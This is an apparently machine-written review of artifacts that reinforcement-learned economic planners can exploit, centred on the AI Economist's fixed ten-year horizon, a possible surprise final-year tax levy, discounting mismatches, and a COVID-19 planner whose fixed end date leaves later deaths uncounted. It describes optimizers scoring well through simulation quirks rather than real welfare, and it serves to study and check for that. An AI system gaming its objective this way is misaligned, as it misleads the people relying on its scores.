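# Numerical and episode-structure artifacts exploited by reinforcement-learned economic planners

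## How a planner is trained in a simulated economy, and what counts as an artifact

A learned planner is a program that sets taxes or other policy in a simulated economy and learns by trial and error to raise a welfare score, a single number that represents how well the simulated population is doing. The members of that population, called taxpayers or agents, work, trade and pay tax. They usually learn too, changing their habits when the tax rules change. Learned planners appeal to economists because governments have little room to experiment with whole tax systems, and the equations of optimal tax theory become unmanageable once people trade with one another over many years. In a simulation, a planner can try millions of tax schedules and keep the ones that score well.

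A simulation also has features that its builders chose for convenience, such as a fixed end date and sometimes a population of only four taxpayers. Training favors whatever raises the planner's score, and some of the gain may come from these features and have no bearing on how a real country should tax people. Researchers have seldom measured how much of the gain comes from them.

Most of the evidence comes from one line of work. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020) presented a tax planner built at Salesforce Research and Harvard University. A reworked version, *The AI Economist* (2021), followed in August 2021 and was published in *Science Advances* in May 2022. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) still treats the system as central to research on learned tax policy, and notes that few results in the wider field of reinforcement learning for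 macroeconomics have been independently replicated.

### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning trains a program, here a neural network, with a reward signal instead of instructions. At each time step, the network receives an observation of its surroundings and returns a probability for each available action. It draws one action, the surroundings change, and it receives a number called the reward. After many steps, an algorithm adjusts the network so that actions followed by higher total reward become more probable. The resulting rule from observations to actions is called a policy, a technical term unrelated to government policy. A discount factor slightly below 1 makes later rewards count slightly less than earlier ones. An episode is one complete run of the simulated world, after which everything resets, and the horizon is the number of time steps in it. The method needs no equations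 for how the world works, only a simulator that supplies experience. According to Rawat, the drawback is that these algorithms are sensitive to their starting point and tuning, and can settle on a poor policy without any outward sign.

In the AI Economist, the taxpayers and the planner both learn in this way, through two-level training. At the inner level, each taxpayer looks for the behavior that serves it best under the current taxes. At the outer level, the planner looks for the taxes that give the highest welfare score, given how the taxpayers behave. Zheng and colleagues update both sides during the same episodes, rather than running one search to completion inside the other. They see little point in training a planner against taxpayers whose behavior is frozen, since almost any tax would look harmless if people never reacted to it.

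Joint learning is unstable because each new tax schedule changes which behavior is best for the taxpayers, and each change in their behavior changes the reward the planner gets from a schedule. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022) therefore first train the taxpayers in an economy without taxes, then introduce taxes gradually. All taxpayers share a single neural network, but they behave differently because the network receives each one's skill, position and holdings as input.

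### Gather-Trade-Build

Most of the results come from Gather-Trade-Build, a simulated economy in which taxpayers move around a grid. With four taxpayers, the grid is 25 by 25 cells. Water blocks some paths, and wood and stone appear at random on certain cells.

At every time step, each taxpayer picks one of 50 actions: moving in one of four directions, placing one of 44 trade orders, building a house, or doing nothing. A taxpayer who steps onto a cell that holds wood or stone collects one unit, and a taxpayer with high gathering skill sometimes gets a second. The cell then stays empty until more wood or stone appears.

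Agents trade wood and stone on an open market. Each order is to buy or sell one unit at a whole-number price from 0 to 10 coins, and it expires after 50 steps if unfilled. When a buyer's price matches or exceeds a seller's, the trade goes through at the price of whichever order came first.

A house costs one wood and one stone. It occupies the cell where its builder stands and earns the builder between 10 and 30 coins, depending on skill. In the 2020 version, the four taxpayers earned 11.3, 13.3, 16.5 and 22.2 coins per house. Zheng and colleagues think of these coins as payment from a wider economy that the simulation leaves out. Only building creates coins, while trade transfers them between taxpayers.

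Every move, harvest, trade and house also adds to a taxpayer's accumulated labor, by an amount that depends on the type of action and is the same for everyone. Because taxpayers earn different amounts per house for the same labor, they learn different occupations, which the program does not assign. The least skilled gather and sell materials, and the most skilled one buys materials and builds houses.

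Zheng and colleagues divide each 1,000-step episode into ten tax years of 100 steps. At the start of each year the planner sets a marginal rate for each of seven intervals of income, called brackets. The marginal rate is the share the government takes of each extra coin earned within the bracket. If the rate is 10 percent up to 10 coins and 20 percent beyond, for example, someone who earns 30 coins owes 1 coin on the first ten and 4 on the rest. Income is the change in a taxpayer's coins since the year began. At the end of the year the government collects the tax and returns all of it to taxpayers in equal shares, regardless of what each one paid. This lump-sum rebate makes the tax redistributive. Taxpayers observe the current rates and how much of the tax year has passed. The planner observes everyone's holdings and the state of the market, but not anyone's skill.

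Zheng and colleagues calibrated some of these numbers to real data. They tuned the skills, the labor costs and the curvature of the taxpayers' utility until incomes in the four-taxpayer economy, under a copy of the 2018 US federal tax, roughly matched the US income distribution of that year. The length of the episode and the shape of the map are not based on real data.

### What the taxpayers and the planner maximize

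A taxpayer's utility at any moment depends on the coins it holds, C, and the labor it has accumulated, L:

u = (C^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η) − L

The constant η, which is greater than zero, controls how quickly the utility of an extra coin falls as a taxpayer gets richer. *The AI Economist* sets it to 0.23, so one more coin adds about 0.35 units of utility for someone who holds 100 coins and about 0.20 for someone who holds 1,000, but each unit of labor always lowers utility by the same amount. Eventually the coins from another house are not worth the labor of building it, and a tax on that income makes this happen sooner. Wood and stone do not appear in the formula, so a stockpile is worth only the coins it will later bring in. At each step the taxpayer's reward is the change in u.

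The planner works toward one of two scores. The score that Zheng and colleagues used for their first headline result is equality times productivity. Productivity is the total number of coins that the N taxpayers hold. Equality starts from the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality built from the differences between every pair of people:

Gini = Σᵢ Σⱼ |Cᵢ − Cⱼ| / (2N × Σᵢ Cᵢ)

equality = 1 − Gini × N / (N − 1)

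welfare = equality × productivity

Equality is 1 when everyone holds the same amount and 0 when one person holds everything.

Multiplied out, the score is a weighted sum of the taxpayers' holdings. If taxpayers are ranked from the poorest, number 1, to the richest, number N, the person at rank k has the weight 2(N − k)/(N − 1). For four taxpayers the weights are 2, 4/3, 2/3 and 0. The richest person's weight is always 0, so their coins add nothing to the score until tax or trade moves some of them to somebody else. For example, holdings of 100, 200, 300 and 1,000 coins score about 667. If the richest person gives 50 coins to each of the others, the score rises to about 867, a gain of 30 percent, even though no more houses have been built. This follows from the definition of the score, so it holds for any planner that maximizes it.

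The other score is a weighted average of the taxpayers' utilities:

welfare = Σᵢ ωᵢ × uᵢ, with ωᵢ proportional to 1/Cᵢ and all weights adding up to 1

This score gives poorer people more weight, and its label can mislead. The 2020 version used "utilitarian" in its usual sense, with equal weight for everybody, and called this score "inverse income-weighted". The 2022 version uses "utilitarian" for the inverse-income weights, and its headline figure for utilitarian welfare is based on those weights.

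The planner's reward at each step is the change in its score since the previous step, whichever score is used. Without discounting, these rewards add up over an episode to the score on the final step. Zheng and colleagues discount rewards by a factor of 0.998 per step, so a reward 500 steps away counts for about 0.37 of an immediate one. They did not tune this factor for performance.

### The yardstick and the headline gains

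A planner's welfare score is compared mainly with that of the Saez tax, which is based on a formula the economist Emmanuel Saez derived in 2001 for the best marginal rate at each level of income. The rate at a given income should be high if many people earn more than that, because they all pay it on part of their income. It should be low if many people earn about that much, because it discourages them from earning more, and lower still if their incomes respond strongly to tax (the elasticity). It should also be lower the more society cares about the people above that income. Saez's model assumes that the government sets taxes once and each person decides once how much to work. Zheng and colleagues apply the formula to Gather-Trade-Build using the simulated taxpayers' recent incomes. They also compare the planner with a free market without taxes and with the 2018 US federal tax schedule.

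Zheng and colleagues first tested the learning method in a one-step economy, where theory already gives the optimal tax. Each of 100 taxpayers chose an amount of labor once. The planner's schedule came out very close to the Saez tax, with no significant difference in welfare, so the method can find a known optimum. Any lead over the Saez tax in Gather-Trade-Build must therefore come from something the one-step economy lacks. It could come from trade between taxpayers or the passage of time, both of which matter to real tax policy. It could also come from the final day, the particular map or the population of four, which are harder to justify as economic assumptions.

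In the 2020 version, the planner beat the Saez tax by 16 percent on equality times productivity in an economy of four taxpayers. Compared with the free market, it raised equality by 47 percent and lowered productivity by 11 percent. The 2022 version reports a lead over the Saez tax of more than 12 percent on the same score and more than 8 percent on the utilitarian score, again with four taxpayers (the lead persists with ten). Much of the improvement comes from redistribution. Transfers from the most skilled taxpayer to the others were 46 percent larger than under the comparison taxes, and equality was at least 9 percent higher. One would expect this from a planner trained on this score, given the rank weights above.

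The 16 and 12 percent figures come from different experiments. For the later one, Zheng and colleagues gave the Saez tax the elasticity that worked best for it, instead of one estimated from simulated data. They also made each taxpayer's starting location depend on skill instead of chance, and they trained for longer. Each change could have affected the result, but the published figures do not show by how much. The later comparison is fairer, at least in its choice of elasticity.

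Rawat calls the result "suggestive rather than decisive" because the ranking of tax systems depends on the welfare score and on limiting the simulated taxpayers' responses to the actions available to them. Zheng and colleagues also caution that conclusions from Gather-Trade-Build are not meant for the real world.

### Artifact and policy insight

That caution covers the simulation as a whole, but it doesn't identify which parts of the result would change if the simulation were built a little differently. Modelers have faced this problem before. In *Errors and Artefacts in Agent-Based Modelling*, Galán, Izquierdo and colleagues (2009) classified the errors and artefacts that can arise while researchers develop an agent-based model, a simulation of interacting individuals, and proposed ways to avoid them.

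The main test for artifacts in learned planners is whether a gain survives changes to settings that are not part of the economic question. Suppose the question is how steeply to tax high incomes in a population of unequal skill. The distribution of skill is part of that question, so the best tax schedule can reasonably change when skills change. The length of the simulation is an unrelated setting, and the result should not depend on whether it stops after 1,000 steps or 1,300. An artifact is a gain, or a feature of a learned policy, that depends on such an unrelated setting. A policy insight is a gain or feature that persists when researchers vary these settings and that also has an economic explanation. The explanation is necessary because a gain might survive every variation researchers tried and still depend on a setting they didn't think to vary.

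Whether a setting distorts the results can depend on the question. Simulating only four taxpayers is no distortion in a study of a village with four households, but it is in a study of a national income tax.

Five settings matter most in the AI Economist and its successors. Every episode ends on a preset day, and nothing after that day affects anyone's reward. The tax brackets have fixed edges and the planner picks rates from a coarse list, so the planner and the taxpayers can both adapt to the edges and steps themselves. The population is tiny, so one person's decisions can shift market prices and everyone's rebate. The map is a single arrangement of water, wood and stone, and a tax schedule may suit only that arrangement. Training time is finite, and taxpayers who have not finished learning may accept taxes they would later learn to avoid.

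Later systems have kept these choices. *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025) evaluates a newer kind of planner on the same economy, with four taxpayers, a 25 by 25 map, 1,000 steps and a tax change every 100 steps. In *LLM Economist* (2025), a language model proposes the tax schedule, but the schedule is still tied to the current US federal brackets and the planner can act only once per tax year.

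A statistically significant gain can still be an artifact. Zheng and colleagues repeated each four-taxpayer experiment with ten random seeds, which are different starting points for the random number generator, and their gains pass the usual tests, which rules out a lucky run. But all ten runs share the same last day, brackets and map, so an artifact of any of these would show up in all ten and look reliable. The learned schedules do agree closely across seeds, with a median distance of 0.15 between two schedules from the same setting, on a measure that compares them rate by rate.

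Zheng and colleagues varied two of the five settings, the map and the head count, and trained afresh for each combination. The planner had the highest average welfare in every one, though in one case its lead over the US federal schedule was not significant. Its schedules changed a good deal, with a median distance of 0.57 between settings. Zheng and colleagues take this as a sign of how well the method adapts, and they are probably right about some of the variation, since who can reach the wood is an economic fact about a place. The results across maps therefore give some support to the claim that a trained planner can beat the Saez tax in economies of this type, but much less to the claim that any particular pattern of rates is good policy.

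A single finding can combine a real insight with an artifact. When the tax rate in the second-highest bracket rises, the incomes of the two least skilled taxpayers fall, although neither earns enough to reach that bracket. The most skilled taxpayer buys less wood and stone, so prices drop and the people who sell materials lose income. The Saez formula assumes that one person's response to tax doesn't affect other people's incomes, so a planner that allows for this spillover has found a real effect that the formula omits. In an economy of four, however, a single builder accounts for much of the demand. The direction of the effect could well hold in a large market, but its size may depend heavily on the number of taxpayers. Separating the insight from the artifact would require a run with more taxpayers.

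An artifact is also different from a wrong assumption about behavior. Simulated taxpayers are designed to be as rational as training can make them, while real people are less rational. Rawat's point about missing responses is also a criticism of how the simulation models behavior. A better model of people, perhaps with data from experiments, would address that criticism but would not remove an artifact, which is a flaw in the simulated economy. For example, in an economy that everyone knows will end at step 1,000, a taxpayer who never makes a mistake stops gathering wood around step 990, because there is no longer time to turn it into a house or find a buyer, and leftover wood is worth nothing. The taxpayer's decision is correct, and so is the response of a planner that learns to set taxes around such decisions, but no real tax authority faces a final day.

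## Ten tax years and a known last day: the fixed horizon in Gather-Trade-Build

A taxpayer who stops gathering wood around step 990 loses little. The known end of the episode matters more for taxes, because it changes how strongly taxpayers react to rates in the tenth and last tax year (steps 901 to 1,000), and therefore which rates score well that year. A planner could raise its score by treating year ten differently from the other nine.

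### Why year ten is different

In Gather-Trade-Build, walking one step or collecting one unit of wood or stone takes 0.21 units of labor, and building a house takes 2.1. A taxpayer who walks 18 steps to collect one wood and one stone has used 4.2 units of labor and needs 2.1 more to build. The 4.2 units can't be recovered, and in year ten the only remaining choice is to build or let the materials go to waste.

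In earlier years, a taxpayer facing a high rate can also keep the materials and build the next year, when the rate may be lower. Simulated taxpayers learn to shift income between tax years. They cannot postpone income in year ten, the last year, so their income should respond less to the tax rate. By the logic of the Saez formula, a weaker response justifies a higher rate.

The rebate also makes most people richer, which slightly reduces their reason to work the next year. With the utility function in *The AI Economist*, someone whose holdings rise from 300 to 400 coins values the next coin about 6 percent less. The last rebate doesn't discourage work because it arrives at step 1,000, when nobody can act any more.

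All of this favors heavier redistribution in year ten, but two rules of the simulation limit it. The tax falls only on coins gained during the year, so the planner cannot touch earlier savings. Taxpayers also see the year's rates from its first step, so a surprise rate increase can affect only the wood and stone they carry over from year nine. Zheng and colleagues do not report how much wood and stone people carry over.

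### A levy in the last year

An example shows the possible gain from such a levy. It measures labor in coins, so a job that takes 20 coins' worth of labor is worth doing for anything above 20 coins, and it ignores the rebate for now. Late in one year, a taxpayer does 40 coins' worth of labor to gather materials. Early the next year, the taxpayer does another 20 coins' worth to turn them into a house, which earns 100 coins.

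Once the stock is gathered, the taxpayer builds as long as 100 coins minus the tax covers the remaining 20 of labor, which holds for any rate up to 80 percent. Before gathering, the after-tax coins must cover all 60 of labor, so the job is worth starting only at rates up to 40 percent. A rate between 40 and 80 percent therefore stops gathering if the taxpayer expects it, but doesn't change building if the tax is unexpected.

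Suppose the taxpayer does this job once in each of the ten years. A steady rate of 40 percent collects 400 coins over the episode. If the planner instead charges 40 percent for nine years and then, without warning, 80 percent in year ten, it collects 440, a gain of 10 percent. A taxpayer who foresees the higher rate may skip gathering in year nine, in which case the planner collects 360 coins, 40 fewer than at the steady rate, and the economy loses a house. Or the taxpayer may hurry to build before step 900 and pay year nine's 40 percent, which brings the total back to 400.

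The known end matters in this example even when the taxpayer already has the stock. Suppose the simulation had an eleventh year with a tax rate of 40 percent. A taxpayer with stock in year ten could wait and earn 60 coins after tax for 20 of labor, a surplus of 40. With the discount factor that Zheng and colleagues use, a surplus one tax year away is worth about 0.82 of its face value, or 33. Building now would then be worthwhile only at rates up to about 47 percent. Because the simulation actually ends after year ten, the taxpayer cannot wait, and building is worthwhile at rates up to 80 percent.

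Two details of the real simulation change these thresholds. First, with four taxpayers and an equal rebate, each person gets back a quarter of their own tax. A builder with stock in hand would then build even at a rate of 100 percent, since 25 coins still exceed 20, and would start gathering at rates up to 53 percent. Second, the share of labor that comes before building varies with the map. The example assumes that gathering takes twice as much labor as building, which matches the 18-step walk above. If the wood and stone lie next to the taxpayer, gathering them takes only 0.84 units of labor against 2.1 for building. With the total cost still at 60, the highest rate that leaves building unchanged falls from 80 to 57 percent. The planner therefore has the most incentive to impose the levy on maps where materials are far away.

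Economists know this problem from the taxation of existing capital. A one-time tax on factories that already exist raises money without reducing their number. If owners expect the tax, however, they build fewer. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave the general argument in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). A plan that is best when announced can stop being best once people have acted on it, which economists call time inconsistency. A government free to choose again each year will then abandon the plan. People foresee this, and everyone can end up worse off than under a fixed rule.

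The temptation to tax what already exists is therefore a real policy problem, and a planner that ran into it would have learned something about economics. But a real government that seizes the returns on past investment damages its reputation and has to face investors the next year. The simulated planner faces no such consequence in the final year, and the artifact arises because that year is the same in every episode.

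The way the planner learns makes a year-ten levy more likely. Its learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), credits each decision with the rewards that come after it. If a high rate in year ten discourages gathering in year nine, the loss comes before the year-ten decision and doesn't affect the update to that decision. The planner learns to do what is best from step 901 onward, given whatever stock it finds, like the government in Kydland and Prescott's argument that chooses again each year.

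The taxpayers train with taxes in force for a billion steps, or about a million episodes, so they have ample opportunity to learn what happens in year ten. The year-ten rate is therefore likely to be high and largely expected, which could lower welfare as easily as raise it. This prediction follows from the rules of the simulation and the learning algorithm, and nobody has measured the effect.

The comparison with the Saez tax is still uneven. Zheng and colleagues compute the Saez rates from a pool of recent incomes that mixes all ten tax years, so the formula can't treat the last one differently. The US federal schedule is also the same every year, so if treating year ten differently helps at all, only the learned planner can benefit.

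### Discounting and the reported score

The 2020 version of *The AI Economist* reports a score equal to equality at the end of the episode times productivity over the whole episode, which is essentially the undiscounted sum of the planner's rewards. But the planner trains on the discounted sum. With a discount factor of 0.998 per step, the reward on step 1,000 has 0.998^999, or about 0.135, times the weight of the reward on step 1.

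The trained objective is easier to interpret after regrouping its terms. Write W_t for the welfare score at step t, γ for the discount factor and H for the horizon. The score starts at zero, because nobody holds any coins at first, and therefore

Σₜ γ^t (W_t − W_{t−1}) = γ^H × W_H + (1 − γ) × Σ_{t<H} γ^t × W_t

The first term on the right is the last day's score, weighted by 0.135. The second is a weighted sum of the scores on all earlier days, with weights that add up to 0.863. The planner therefore trains mostly on how equal and productive the economy is before the last day, especially in the early years, although its published score depends on the last day.

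Suppose a transfer raises the score by 100 and the increase lasts. It adds 82 to the training objective if it happens at the end of year one, but only 13.5 if it happens at the end of year ten. Either way, it adds 100 to the reported score. Discounting therefore favors early redistribution, and the learned planner probably doesn't maximize the score used in the headline comparison. This mismatch would tend to understate what the method could achieve.

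A planner that discounts future rewards still has an incentive for a last-year levy. At step 901, the discounting from the 900 steps already gone scales every remaining reward equally, so it doesn't change which rates are best. Discounting does weaken the planner's reasons to prepare for year ten in earlier years, but once year ten arrives, the planner faces the same choice as in a fresh 100-step episode with the same holdings.

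The taxpayers also discount by a factor of 0.998 per step, or 0.82 per tax year. If a tax year stands for a calendar year, that is an interest rate of 22 percent. Taxpayers receive coins when they build but pay the tax at the end of the year, so a 50 percent tax feels like 41 percent on a coin earned on the first day and the full 50 percent on a coin earned on the last. Real taxpayers also gain from paying later, but much less at ordinary interest rates.

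### How reinforcement learning treats a time limit

Researchers in reinforcement learning have studied fixed time limits outside economics. A learner such as the planner trains both a policy and a value function, which predicts the reward still to come from the current situation. The algorithm uses this prediction to estimate whether an action turned out better or worse than expected. When an episode stops, the algorithm must assign a value to what would have come next, and the right value depends on why the episode stopped.

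*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) separates two cases. If the time limit is part of the task, nothing comes after it, so the remaining value is zero and the learner should receive the remaining time as an input. Without that input, two situations that look identical can call for opposite actions because one occurs early and the other just before the end, and the learned policy can be poor or unstable. If the limit is only there for convenience, such as to give the learner more varied experience, the algorithm should add the value function's prediction for the state where the run was cut off. This technique, called bootstrapping, lets the learner account for rewards beyond the limit.

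Gather-Trade-Build falls between the two. The economic question has no last day, so the limit is a convenience, but Zheng and colleagues' objective sums rewards only up to step 1,000, as if the world ended there. A true time limit also calls for an input giving the time remaining. The published lists of inputs include progress within the current tax year, but not the number of the tax year or the steps left in the episode.

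The planner and the taxpayers can still work out roughly how late it is. The total number of coins never falls during an episode, because trade and tax only move them around, so the planner can use it as a rough clock. Both also have a recurrent layer, which carries memory from one step to the next and resets at the start of each episode. A taxpayer with an unreliable sense of time would keep gathering too late or stop too early. If the planner could tell the time better than the taxpayers, some surprise would remain after training, and so would some of the gain from a levy.

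Bootstrapping at step 1,000 would be a small change to the training program. Zheng and colleagues already collect experience in stretches of 200 steps, so the algorithm has to estimate the value of continuing at steps 200, 400, 600 and 800. The estimate at step 1,000 would be less reliable, because taxpayers are richest then and the simulation ends before the algorithm can observe what people that rich do next.

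### What the published schedules show

Zheng and colleagues publish tax schedules averaged over all ten tax years, so a last-year effect would not be visible in them. A bracket taxed at 20 percent for nine years and 100 percent in the tenth has an average rate of 28 percent, the same as a bracket taxed at 28 percent every year. The 2020 version of *The AI Economist* also omits the variation around the learned averages, although Zheng and colleagues write there that the schedule changes from one tax period to the next. The later version adds error bars across episodes but still gives only one average per bracket.

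For the later version, they recorded statistics for each of the ten tax years in the last 400 episodes of every group of runs. They could therefore chart rates by tax year, with 400 schedules behind each point, without any new training. The closest thing they publish shows the most skilled taxpayer's income by year in a single episode.

No published work on the AI Economist or its successors appears to break down the learned rates by tax year. Rawat describes the learned schedule as having its highest marginal rates on middle incomes, which again describes the average. *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025) keeps the same ten tax years, so the same question applies to its system. *TaxAgent* (2025) comes nearest, but it uses a different simulator in which a language model sets the taxes. One of its example prompts lists the rates for six past months, with US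 federal rates of up to 37 percent in the first three and a steeper schedule that reaches 45 percent in the next three. This is a single example from the middle of a run, so it can't show what happens at the end.

A chart by tax year would also be noisy, because the training method rewards the planner for keeping its choices somewhat random. Rawat explains this reward as a way to expose taxpayers to many tax rates. A levy would then appear as a shift in the average rate.

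### The planner that could not see the economy

Gasztowtt, Smith and colleagues (2024) give indirect evidence in *Large Legislative Models*. They tested whether the AI Economist's planner uses its observations at all. They replaced every observation, including taxpayers' holdings and the state of the market, with a fixed list of ones and trained the planner in Gather-Trade-Build. Performance did not drop. They repeated the experiment with three random seeds and concluded that the best tax rates in this economy can be static, meaning they need not depend on what is happening in it.

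If that is right, a last-year levy cannot explain much of the planner's lead, because a static schedule has the same rates in year ten as in year one. The planner in the experiment receives only ones as input, so it also cannot infer the year from the total number of coins.

A planner without observations could still count steps. Gasztowtt and colleagues kept the original network architecture, which in Zheng and colleagues' design includes a recurrent layer. That layer updates its memory at every step, even though the planner sets taxes only once every 100 steps. With a constant input, the memory starts from the same point and follows the same path in every episode. The memory at step 901 can differ from the memory at step 1, so the network can set different tax rates at each. The planner could therefore follow a fixed sequence of ten tax schedules, with a levy in the last one.

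It is less clear whether the planner would learn to do so. Zheng and colleagues train the recurrent layers on sequences of 50 steps in the 2020 version and 25 in the later one, so the training signal never spans a whole tax year. Learning to count to 900 under these conditions would be difficult, but the memory doesn't have to count exactly. It could drift slowly through the episode by chance, and the planner could learn to treat late states differently from early ones. The memory could also settle to a constant value within the first year, and then every later year would look the same to the planner.

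The static explanation seems more likely, and it makes a large last-year effect less plausible. But with only three seeds, a difference of a few percent could go unnoticed. A more direct experiment would make the planner choose one schedule at the start of the episode and keep it for all ten years. If welfare stayed the same, neither counting nor a levy could contribute much to the result. If it fell, the chart of rates by tax year would show whether the loss came from year ten or from adjustments throughout the episode.

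### Checks on the horizon

Plotting the rates by tax year is the easiest check, but a rise in year ten would not be conclusive by itself. Taxpayers hold more coins in later years and houses fill up the map, so the best rates may change gradually for reasons unrelated to the end of the episode. A final-year levy should appear as a jump between years nine and ten that does not continue an earlier trend.

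Lengthening the episode can test whether the tax increase in year ten depends on the end date. If a planner trained on fifteen tax years raises its rates in year fifteen instead of year ten, the increase does depend on it. If it still raises them in year ten, the cause is probably something about the economy at that stage, such as the wealth people have accumulated by then.

If the economy runs for 500 extra steps, the taxpayers need to retrain in it, because they learned to let their stocks run down before step 1,000. They can retrain with the old planner held fixed or with a new one. Keeping the old planner shows how its schedule performs when its last year is no longer the last, and training a new one shows which schedule the planner would choose instead.

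A longer episode also changes the economy. Coins accumulate and agents spend them only on wood and stone, so each extra coin becomes less valuable while labor remains just as burdensome. Houses are permanent and take up space. Even in the 2020 version's free market, the second most skilled taxpayer builds several houses early, then switches to collecting and selling materials. A result that changes with episode length may therefore reflect a richer and more crowded economy, so the pattern around the last year is better evidence of a horizon effect than the overall welfare score.

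Another option is to end the episode at random. If the simulation stops after any step with a probability of 0.1 percent, the average episode still lasts 1,000 steps, but no step is known to be the last. There is always a good chance that materials in hand will be useful later and that the planner will have people to tax next year. A constant chance of ending has the same effect on expected rewards as extra discounting by 0.999 per step. Combined with Zheng and colleagues' discount factor of 0.998, this gives about 0.997, so their factor would have to rise to about 0.999 to keep the taxpayers as patient as before. A random end also removes the need for a clock, because the expected time remaining is always the same.

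Valuing leftover stock keeps the fixed end but makes it less abrupt. At step 1,000 the simulation would credit each taxpayer with coins for unused wood and stone, and the planner's score would have to include them. In the levy example, suppose leftover stock is worth the 40 in labor spent gathering it. The taxpayer then builds only if the after-tax coins cover the remaining 20 of labor plus the 40 that the stock is worth unbuilt, so the highest rate that leaves building unchanged is 40 percent. The same rate applies to someone who hasn't gathered yet, so the gain from a surprise disappears. If the price credited for leftover stock is too high, taxpayers will hoard materials, and if it equals the price of the last trade, two taxpayers can inflate it with one trade at 10 coins. An average price over the whole episode would be harder to manipulate.

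The closest published test of a time setting is in *LLM Economist*, which varies the length of the tax year, meaning the number of steps between changes in the tax schedule. Workers' utility changes by more than 2,000 units per step right after a new schedule, and this change fades into noise within 120 steps, so a tax year of 128 steps is long enough for them to adapt. The experiments do not change the end of the run.

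In *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), Gilbert, Dean and colleagues list the choice of horizon among four kinds of design risk in reinforcement learning. They propose that developers publish documents explaining such choices and update the documents as the system is evaluated. For a tax planner, such a document would explain why episodes last 1,000 steps and give the results at other lengths.

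A learned policy can also pass a horizon test and still be bad. In *Completion vs Optimality*, Maass and Janzen (2026) studied problems in which the most rewarding action today causes damage that builds up over time. One of their simulations follows a bricklayer through a career of 49 yearly steps. Hard work brings more reward now but wears out the knee, and a preservation score that starts at 1 tracks how much of the knee is left. They fixed the mix of tasks and used PPO, the same learning algorithm as the AI Economist, to learn how hard to work each year. They trained policies on horizons of 13, 20, 30 and 49 years, with ten seeds each, and evaluated all of them on the full career.

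At every horizon, six to eight of the ten seeds converged to nearly the same behavior, with effort starting at its maximum and then declining steadily. Their final preservation score was 0.523 ± 0.001 at every horizon. A reference plan that Maass and Janzen computed backward from the last year kept the score at 0.794. The learned policies were stable across horizons because they settled on maximum effort within the first 1 percent of training, before career length could affect them.

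A second simulation, of a basketball career of up to 20 seasons, gave the same pattern at three of four horizons, with a smaller gap of 0.150 to the reference plan. The two simulations share an underlying program, and neither has a planner or taxes. Still, a tax planner that settled early on a mediocre schedule would look equally stable at 1,000, 1,500 and 2,000 steps.

Maass and Janzen could detect the problem because they could compute a good plan for comparison. Gather-Trade-Build has far too many possible states for that. Zheng and colleagues validated their method in a one-step economy, which has no second period in which a surprise could occur, but they note that economic theory has concrete results for two-step economies. Two steps are enough to include a stock of materials, a last day and a levy, so a planner trained in such an economy could be compared with the known best policy,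 both with and without the power to commit to its rates in advance.

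## Pandemic policy: costs that fall after the last simulated day

In a tax simulation, the last day mainly affects what people do with leftover materials and how heavily the planner can tax them. In a simulated epidemic, deaths can occur after the last day and go uncounted, so a planner that holds infections down until then gets as much credit for postponing a death past that day as for preventing it.

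### The COVID-19 simulation

In 2021 Alex Trott, Sunil Srinivasa and colleagues at Salesforce Research applied the AI Economist's two-level training to the US response to COVID-19. Their simulation has 52 learning agents, made up of the federal government and 51 governors, one for each state and one for Washington, D.C. Each governor sets the strictness of local restrictions on a ten-level scale and must keep the chosen level for 28 days. Every 90 days the federal government sets a subsidy for residents, worth up to $20,000 per person per year. By default, each step in the released code is one day and an episode lasts 540 days, from 22 March 2020 to mid-September 2021.

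The disease follows a susceptible-infected-recovered (SIR) model, which Trott and colleagues fitted to data from each state. Susceptible people catch the disease from infected people, who then either die or recover and become immune. Stricter rules raise unemployment and, after a delay of about four weeks, reduce transmission. Starting on 12 January 2021 (day 296), vaccination makes up to 3,000 people per million immune each day.

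A governor's welfare score is a weighted average of a health score, which falls with every death in the state, and an economic score, which rises with the state's output and the subsidies it receives. The federal score is calculated the same way for the whole country, minus the cost of the subsidies.

The learned policies were log-linear, meaning that the logarithm of each action's probability is a weighted sum of the inputs, so a reader can see which inputs matter. They achieved significantly higher welfare than the policies the US followed. The best ones responded strongly to recovery and vaccination rates, and still performed well when the simulation's infection rates were too high or too low. In *Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design using the AI Economist*, a Salesforce post that accompanied the study, Trott and colleagues describe the work as a proof of concept that is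 not designed to inform real policy.

### How a fixed end date hides deaths

The SIR model has two equations. If x is the susceptible share of the population and y the infected share, then

dx/dt = −γσxy

dy/dt = γσxy − γy

Here 1/γ is the average time a person stays infectious. The reproduction number σ is the number of people one infected person would infect if everyone else were susceptible. Restrictions lower σ from its normal value, σ₀. Infections grow while σx is above 1 and shrink while it is below 1. An epidemic can therefore restart after restrictions end if x is still above 1/σ₀, the herd immunity threshold.

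Ketcheson (2020), in *Optimal control of an SIR epidemic through finite-time non-pharmaceutical intervention*, uses values close to early estimates for COVID-19: an infectious period of 10 days, a normal reproduction number of 3 and a death rate of 0.6 percent among those infected. Suppose that 1,000 people in a population of one million are infected on the first day, that restrictions last exactly one year, and that no vaccine ever arrives. The model then gives these approximate results:

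| Restrictions during the year | Deaths by day 365 | Deaths afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,640 | 0 | 5,640 |
| Contact reduced by 45 percent | 4,000 | close to 0 | 4,000 |
| Contact reduced by two-thirds | 180 | 5,440 | 5,620 |

Under the strictest policy, 97 percent of people are still susceptible on day 365 and about 500 are infected. Once contact returns to normal, the epidemic is almost as large as if the government had done nothing. A planner whose episode ends on day 365 is scored only on the deaths in the first column, and if its reward depends mostly on health, it will choose the strictest policy.

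If a vaccine made everyone immune on day 366, the strictest policy's score would be justified, because total deaths would stay near 180. The score is the same with or without the vaccine, so the planner's choice depends on an unstated assumption about day 366.

Without a vaccine, no temporary restrictions can bring total deaths below about 4,000 in this example. *How Best Can Finite-Time Social Distancing Reduce Epidemic Final Size?* (Bliman and Duprez, 2020) proves that the share of people who escape infection can approach the herd-immunity threshold but never exceed it. Here the threshold is one-third, so at least two-thirds of the population eventually catch the disease.

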